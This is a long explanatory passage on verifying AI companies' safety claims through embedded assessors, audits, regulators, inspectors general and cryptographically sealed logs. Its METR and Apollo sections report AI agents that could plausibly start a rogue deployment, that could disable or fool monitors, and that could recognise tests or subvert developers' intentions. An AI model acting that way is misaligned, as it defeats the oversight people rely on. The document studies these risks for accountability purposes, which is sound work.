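AI companies' terms of use commonly restrict automated collection of a chatbot's answers and attempts to get around its safeguards. The rules have legitimate purposes, such as stopping competitors from copying a model and criminals from extracting dangerous instructions. But safety researchers often need to do what these rules restrict, and a company that dislikes their results can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Even without a threat, researchers who avoid automation work slowly, which keeps their samples small. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants held 28 conversations in the app by hand, while Transluce simulated more than 50,000.

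American law gives researchers partial protection. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, DC, held, in a case about academics who wanted to create fake accounts on job websites to test for discrimination, that breaking a consumer website's terms of use is not in itself a crime under the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Criminal law can also prevent researchers from testing some subjects at all. Steel and colleagues left child sexual abuse material out of their audit because of its legal status, although it was the first category of harm in the Canadian bill they were examining.

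Some researchers have asked companies for a safe harbour, a public promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, keep to agreed rules and report dangerous findings privately first. This would require little of companies, but they would have to distinguish honest testers from people who only claim to be testing. Researchers can instead negotiate with companies. Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and published the template so that readers can judge how independent Transluce was. The agreements also gave it information that no outsider could have collected. Evaluators who work inside a company get such information too. Researchers whom the companies turn down get neither the information nor permission to test.

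## Outside assessors inside AI companies

OpenAI based its figure of a 65 per cent fall in bad replies about self-harm on real conversations, which outsiders cannot examine with black-box tests. To check the figure, they would need structured access, meaning agreed, limited access to confidential systems or records under rules on security and publication. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company and see systems or information that it does not publish.

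### What an assessor sees, and which claims that can test

A company and an assessor have to agree on what the assessor can see and for how long, who sets the questions, who pays, and who controls publication. A company can be generous on one point and strict on another. For example, it might show an assessor everything but not let her publish any of it.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, distinguish three depths of access to a model. Black-box access is what any user of a public chatbot has. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the training data and development documents. To test a harm-reduction claim, an assessor may also need logs of real use and conversations with staff. The table shows what each kind of evidence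 could add to the 65 per cent claim:

| What the assessor sees | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the old and new models | Whether the new model gives better answers to the same test messages |
| Model internals and private reasoning | Whether it does better only because it recognises a test |
| Logs of real conversations | Whether bad replies became rarer in ordinary use, and how common they were before |
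| Documents and code | How OpenAI defined a bad reply, and which other safeguards changed at the same time |
| Staff | Which results OpenAI left out, and which ones its own researchers doubt |

Logs would help most, because they record both the bad replies and the number of conversations in which one could have occurred. An assessor might not have to read very many. Suppose 5 per cent of the old model's replies were bad, so that a 65 per cent cut would leave 1.75 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, the number of conversations to grade from each version is

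n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. That gives about 480. If only 0.5 per cent of the old replies were bad, it gives about 5,000. Both numbers are minimums, since clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is bad, and it takes a larger sample to confirm that the fall was close to 65 per cent than to show that there was one. The assessor would also have to draw the sample, because a company that chose the conversations could choose flattering ones.

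Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded assessor, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

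The choice of questions can decide an assessment's result. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and that the claim should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. These definitions are more precise than most harm-reduction claims, but they include no comparison with another system. An assessor could therefore confirm that a risk is adequately managed without learning whether the system causes less harm than an older one. An assessor who examines only the company's written claims may also miss a risk that the company never considered.

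Evaluators also need to keep some information secret, such as test questions that a company could train its model on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests.

### Why publishing more may not be enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing the evidence would not create justified trust in the most advanced systems, though it would spare companies all this negotiation. Some details have to stay confidential, and many of the others would mean little to non-experts. Companies also rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether they softened or withheld bad findings. The paper therefore proposes audits, in which independent experts examine non-public information and publish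 their conclusions, as accountants do for company finances.

Such audits can differ greatly in how much they take on trust, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can speak to |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it on the company's word | Mainly the properties of a particular system |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well |
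| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems and processes | The same risks, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deliberate deception | Whether the company has misled them about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and call for research to make them so.

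An AAL-1 audit of the 65 per cent claim might confirm that the new model did better on OpenAI's tests. At AAL-2, auditors could look at how the company sampled real conversations and interview the staff who did it. At AAL-4, they would have to establish that nobody had removed bad conversations from the logs before the auditors received them. The claim would be within the proposed scope, since the paper lists facilitation of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover.

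Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted its advice. But the paper proposes strict rules for auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. It also recommends that conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, which for AI can happen within days. Even with these rules, a reader who cannot see the evidence has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

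### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun. The company says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks.

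OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| Assessor | People and time | What they see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
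| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | In the first, records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
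| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Model internals during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own staff |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out general terms under which the company can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Such delays are standard practice in computer security, but they also mean the public may learn of a problem only after it no longer matters.

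According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will see at least one unreleased OpenAI model but can publish results only on released ones. This is a serious restriction because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to the committee.

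Apollo Research will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same points as open questions. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

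METR has the most freedom to choose its questions at OpenAI, since it will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is evidence of its independence, but a company that might become part of OpenAI is an odd choice for an outside assessor.

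OpenAI says the first assessments cover alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the announced work concerns ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, so the embedded assessors will not check the 65 per cent claim, even though some of them will work in the same offices as the people who could provide the data.

### What METR found at four companies

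Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that those agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have made the deployment robust enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down, though METR expected this to become more plausible within months.

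METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and some could be disabled or fooled. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher could not have run this test through a public chatbot. METR judged that current models would find it much harder than the researcher did to get past the monitoring, because monitors can also read a model's reasoning.

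This last argument depends partly on the companies' word. If a company trained a model to make its reasoning look legible, that reasoning might no longer reflect what the model was doing. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally done this, and METR listed their statements among its evidence. Apollo's access to training records at OpenAI may let it check OpenAI's statement directly.

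The report is about the risk of future harm and does not compare harm with and without a system, so it cannot confirm a harm-reduction claim. It does show that assessors with access can test whether a safeguard works, which is a necessary part of many such claims.

### How METR corrected Anthropic

METR's next major assessment tested one of Anthropic's public statements more directly. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A company whose AI rapidly improves the next AI may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but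 added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Using an index of benchmark scores, METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress in the previous year and a half:

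| Estimate of the new rate of progress | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 |

This compares trends before and after a change, as researchers could for Somalia, and it has the same problem of attribution. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and stressed how uncertain that was. By that estimate, if progress had become twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

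Anthropic's public sentence may therefore have been literally true, but it omitted the company's own doubt, and readers had no way to know that a more hesitant version existed. METR could notice that the public version sounded more certain only because it had access to both.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

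The public cannot check the reasoning behind the estimate of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is respectable and not only commercial, because a company worried about the speed of AI progress should not publish instructions for speeding it up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

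These redactions are hard to describe as "narrow". The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced METR's new access, and its own terms let the company redact any non-public information. Later assessments may reveal more if the October terms limit redactions more strictly. But a rule against publishing commercial secrets may cover most of the interesting evidence about how a company builds its models. Such a rule should affect claims about harm to users less, because knowing the rate of bad replies would not help a competitor much.

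Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Redaction makes assessments hard to repeat. Another evaluator could repeat the benchmark analysis from published scores, but not the judgements that METR based on documents and interviews.

### OpenAI's promise and its programme

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme announced in November falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees in any real way, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

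Assessors need conversations with employees to learn what to ask for. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said of employees. Apollo's terms allow it to talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who is privately worried about safety is unlikely to speak up under those terms, especially after three safety researchers were dismissed that autumn.

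The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. He thinks the programme may satisfy a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

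This access is also broader than what OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. The new assessors can examine training runs and monitoring systems as well as models. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

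OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. The lack of standards is a reasonable argument for starting small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more two months earlier, when there were no standards either.

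### The security case for limits

Companies also have security reasons to limit access. Every assessor with a login is another person a spy could bribe, trick or hack. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure.

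The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft. They came from three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project. The authors warn that their list of risks is incomplete, but they don't use the risks to argue for keeping evaluators out. They describe a stalemate in which companies restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

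They propose matching the controls to the level of access. Assessors should get only the data and permissions they need, for a limited time, under security rules that assume an attacker may already be inside. The company has some of these duties and the evaluator has others. OpenAI's arrangements follow several of these principles, with a secure on-site environment, agreed scopes and end dates.

A rule that assessors see only what they need is harder to apply to an investigation than to a test. Assessors running a fixed set of questions know which model and tools to request. When they are looking for unknown problems, they don't know what to request, and the company would have to predict which documents will matter. This is the best argument for letting assessors read internal messages, despite the risk. A company could reduce that risk by letting them search only on its own computers and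 by excluding subjects such as personnel and model designs. The danger of a stolen laptop is a weak reason to refuse, since OpenAI already provides on-site devices, but the variety of secrets in a company's messages is a stronger one.

### Dependence on goodwill

METR has been unusually open about how much its work depends on companies' cooperation. In its pilot with four companies, any participant could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and participants had no right to approve the final report.

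If companies can withdraw from an assessment without readers being told, the published results can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. Suppose 25 of 100 companies have a serious weakness, and half of those withdraw when an assessor finds it. About 12 weak companies and 75 sound ones remain, so readers would see a weakness in about one company in seven, when the true share is one in four. Naming all participants at the start would prevent this, although fewer companies might then agree to take part.

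Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot act as a check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

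Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. That disagreement is evidence that METR will contradict a company that gives it access, though METR still agreed that the risk was low. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors do not need a bank's permission to stay.

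Until assessors have such powers, their most useful protection is the right to report what they were not shown. METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to its agreement.

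An assessor's right to report that a company refused to share evidence is useful even if the evidence never comes out. Without that right, readers of a report that does not mention ChatGPT's logs can't tell whether the assessor never asked for them or the company refused. When readers know about a refusal, they can ask whether the company had a good reason, and a company that expects this question has more reason to share the evidence.

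The right to report refusals is less useful when the assessor doesn't know what exists. Transluce can report that OpenAI declined to provide a document, but it can't ask for one it doesn't know about, and it is most likely to learn of such documents by talking to staff. The right also doesn't help readers if the company declines to renew the contract, a weakness that inspectors with legal powers would not share.

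## Inspectors with legal powers and checks on sealed records

Some inspectors get their access to AI companies from the law rather than from the deployer, so unlike outside assessors, they don't have to leave when a contract ends. They can demand documents and question officials, and some can fine a company that refuses. They see much more than journalists or academics do, but they have to keep most of it secret.

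### Who can compel access

| Inspector | What they can see | What they can publish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, such as the Pentagon's | Nearly all of the department's records, including classified ones | A report without the protected passages | The defence secretary can halt work on sensitive operations, but must give Congress reasons |
| Legislative auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, if necessary by going to court | Public reports, with separate classified versions | Weaker access to some intelligence records |
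| Committee of lawmakers cleared to see secrets | Classified briefings, and witnesses and documents under subpoena | Hearings and reports, but rarely classified details | A majority has to want the answer |
| Court | Evidence that bears on a case | Judgments and most filings | Someone has to sue, and the US government can withhold state secrets |
| AI regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Company documents, models and source code | Findings without trade secrets | Few staff, and no authority over military systems |

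City auditors, such as those who examined ShotSpotter, are a local version of the first two.

A congressional committee can get an answer quickly, though not always a reliable one. In May 2026 a senator asked Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether the command had checked almost 40 publicly reported attacks on Iranian schools and hospitals. He said it had not, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the attacks, and that only the Minab school matched a US strike. That may be true, but a weekend is very little time to assess so many attacks. Members with clearance could ask for the files behind his answer.

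### The inspector general's report on civilian harm

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and learn from civilian deaths. It had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, and a deadline of September 2025. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) examined the results in report DOWIG-2026-084, dated 13 May 2026. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, although an appendix lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. The department had not fully completed any objective by the deadline.

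Ordinary problems caused some of the delay. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office set up to support commanders. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, and the Army had stopped funding a database of civilian harm.

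The center's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). About a tenth of the military's civilian-protection workforce remains, according to Just Security. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from about ten people to one while the command carried out thousands of strikes in Iran.

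Commanders had asked to keep the civilian protection staff. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) describes a poll in which Hegseth offered commanders three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commands chose the first option, and two rejected all three. Central Command warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". By August 2026, the department was considering a partial restoration.

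The cuts also confound any study of AI targeting, because the military lost most of its civilian-protection staff shortly before a war in which Maven supported almost all its strikes. A rise in the harm rate could be due to the software, the cuts or both. If the rate fell, the software might have reduced harm by more than a simple comparison would show.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that the department was obeying the law. He said it had named a senior official for civilian casualties, as one statute requires, and the center still had full-time staff, as another requires. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, but said that reviews of the center and of the wider policy were under way. The inspectors answered that the first statute also requires the official to oversee a working policy, and that the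 second gives the center specific tasks. The inspectors have the better argument, because a center that has staff but lacks the means to carry out those tasks does not fulfil the law. They could not force the department to accept this view, and both recommendations remained unresolved when they published their report.

Policy officials also refused to let the inspectors watch a steering committee meeting or use the software that tracked the plan's progress. They said the software's data was too inaccurate to support conclusions. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top officers, insisted that it had verified the entries, but the inspectors could not check this without seeing them.

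The Joint Staff asked the inspectors to delete several criticisms from the report but gave no new evidence. Wes Bryant, who used to run the center's harm assessments, called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes that the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and that his successor's ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. But a report this critical is some evidence that the office can still contradict the department.

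### Records that nobody kept

The abandoned database would have given every command the same form for reporting civilian harm and one place to store the results. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General says it was on track for first use in October 2025, although testers had found it unusable at that stage. On the day the report came out, Cooper said the United States had no way to corroborate the reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept points out that the military could have used the database to do this.

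A legal right to see records doesn't help if the records don't exist. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes but assesses the harm from only 400 of them, and finds that 20 harmed civilians. An inspector can check all 400 files and confirm the 20, but the share of all strikes that harmed civilians could still be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of the other 600 did, to 62 per cent, if all of them did. The inspector can interview crews and look for old drone footage, but memories fade and footage gets deleted. Often the most useful finding an inspector can report is that the records are missing.

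In 2024 the GAO found that some department officials did not know what would count as an improvement under the plan. It recommended setting goals and measures to evaluate the plan's effect, but the department rejected that recommendation. An auditor can still check whether officials wrote a policy or filled a post, but has no agreed figure for testing whether civilians are safer.

Lawmakers can fix this only by requiring deployers to create records as well as open them. The EU's AI Act will require many police systems, including facial recognition, to log their operation automatically. Amendments have delayed the Act's rules for such high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act does not cover military systems.

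Turse reports that the Pentagon center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. With nine staff remaining, it may have little choice. But if the assistant tends to dismiss genuine reports of harm, official figures will improve even though the actual harm hasn't changed, so someone should compare a random sample of the assistant's assessments with those of experienced investigators.

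### Powers over AI companies in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly intrusive powers. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and ask for source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model.

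The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

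The Commission's web page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with companies a "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those fail. Dialogue may get information faster than a legal fight. It also suits a small office. Christoph cites a recommendation that the unit supervising these models grow to at least 160 staff by 2030.

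These powers could probably reach much of the evidence behind OpenAI's claim of a 65 per cent fall in bad replies about self-harm. Companies with the most advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the AI Office treated harm to vulnerable users as one of those risks, it could ask how OpenAI sampled conversations and what the starting rate was. But, like OpenAI's embedded assessors, it would judge whether the company manages the risk adequately, not whether the new model is 65 per cent better than the old one. It would also have to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the rates.

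The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

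SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The AI model must also have contributed by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. This definition does not cover a chatbot that gives bad advice to many suicidal people, one at a time, or lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful strikes. The law's ban on misleading statements therefore does not apply to OpenAI's 65 per cent figure or Palantir's claim about protecting civilians.

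SB 53 gives the state summaries and incident reports but no right to inspect a model or its logs, and those reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the public will get a yearly report with anonymised totals. The law's rule on redactions would be useful elsewhere. A company that redacts a published safety document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could later compare the full and redacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

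The law also protects employees who assess critical risks if they take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover going to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would be little help to someone in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

In September 2026 California's attorney general also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as part of an inquiry that began with the Hugging Face breach, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are allegations, and the case is not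 about ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. But a lawsuit lets each side demand the other's documents, and some of what they find may become public at trial.

### Sampling a sealed log

Inspectors' reports ask the public to trust both the inspector and the records. A deployer could reduce the trust needed by committing itself to its records before anyone chooses which ones to examine. The check has four steps:

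1. The deployer logs every use of the system on the day it happens, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the log.
2. An outsider picks entries at random.
3. An inspector with security clearance opens those entries and compares them with other evidence, such as drone video and the software's own files.
4. The inspector publishes only the rate of false entries, or the rate of harm.

The fingerprint is a hash, the kind of short string that investigators use to show that nobody has altered a video. The deployer first adds a long random number to each entry so that an outsider can't guess what a short entry contains and confirm the guess by hashing it. The deployer then hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Changing any entry would change that final hash. To prove that an opened entry belongs to a log of 13,500 strikes,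 the deployer needs to show only about 14 other hashes and none of the other entries.

The deployer has to seal the records before the outsider chooses which entries to check. Otherwise, the deployer could correct those entries and leave the rest false. The outsider also has to know how many entries there are, which reveals the number of uses but nothing about any of them. A public draw, with dice or a lottery machine, would reassure both sides that nobody had rigged the choice.

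Suppose that a share f of the entries is false and the inspector always recognises a false one. The chance that n random draws catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent are false, 59 draws give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. The number needed rises quickly as false entries become rarer:

| Share of entries that are false | Draws needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
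| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of draws needed hardly depends on the size of the log unless the log is small. In a log of 200 entries, ten of them false, 51 draws would be enough to catch at least one false entry. The inspector's skill matters more. An inspector who recognises only four in five false entries needs 74 draws instead of 59.

The log could still contain false entries even if all 59 sampled entries were clean. Five per cent of 13,500 strikes is 675, and an army might need to falsify far fewer than that to hide civilian deaths. The inspector should therefore draw extra entries from strikes near homes, schools and hospitals, where a false entry would matter most. Estimating the rate of harm takes a larger sample than detecting false entries. If the true rate is about 5 per cent, the inspector needs roughly 460 strikes to measure it to within 2 percentage points.

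An inspector cannot find strikes missing from the log by drawing entries at random, but can find them by checking the log against independent casualty records. The inspector takes each incident that outsiders have documented and looks for it in that day's log. If the log contains 36 of the 40 incidents outsiders know of, it covers about 90 per cent of the incidents that outsiders can detect. The deployer has to publish the log's fingerprint every day, before recorders publish their findings. Otherwise, it could add only the incidents that had become public.

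The Pentagon has accepted only three of the 30 or more harmful incidents that Airwars recorded in the Yemen campaign. Its yearly report to Congress recognised no civilian harm from the strikes that the United States declared in Nigeria and Syria in 2025. With a sealed log, an inspector could find out whether the military recorded the other Yemen incidents and rejected them, or never recorded them. A missing entry would not prove concealment, since a casualty recorder may blame the wrong air force, but the inspector could then check flight records. This test works only for deaths that outsiders have recorded.

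### What cryptography and secure computers add

In the sampling check, the public still has to trust the inspector's count. A zero-knowledge proof can remove part of the need for that trust by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

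A mathematical version of the same idea would let an army prove that the log behind its fingerprint has 13,500 entries and that 410 of them record civilian harm, without revealing any of them. The proof would cover every entry, so the army could not publish a total that differed from its log. This takes modest computing power because it only involves counting.

Proving that a particular AI model produced a particular output takes much more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without a proof, such a run takes seconds. Proving one run from each of 500 test conversations would take up to 125 hours on one machine, or about $250 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which an auditor could afford. If the time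 grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one run of a model with a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours. Faster methods have appeared since, but a company could not yet attach such proofs to every reply of a popular chatbot.

A cheaper option is a secure computing environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result, with a signed statement of which program ran. OpenAI could put sampled conversations from before and after its October 2025 update into one, and an outside group could supply the program that grades the replies. The group would learn the rate of bad replies before and after the update without reading anyone's conversation. OpenAI would not see the grading program, so it could not train a model to satisfy it.

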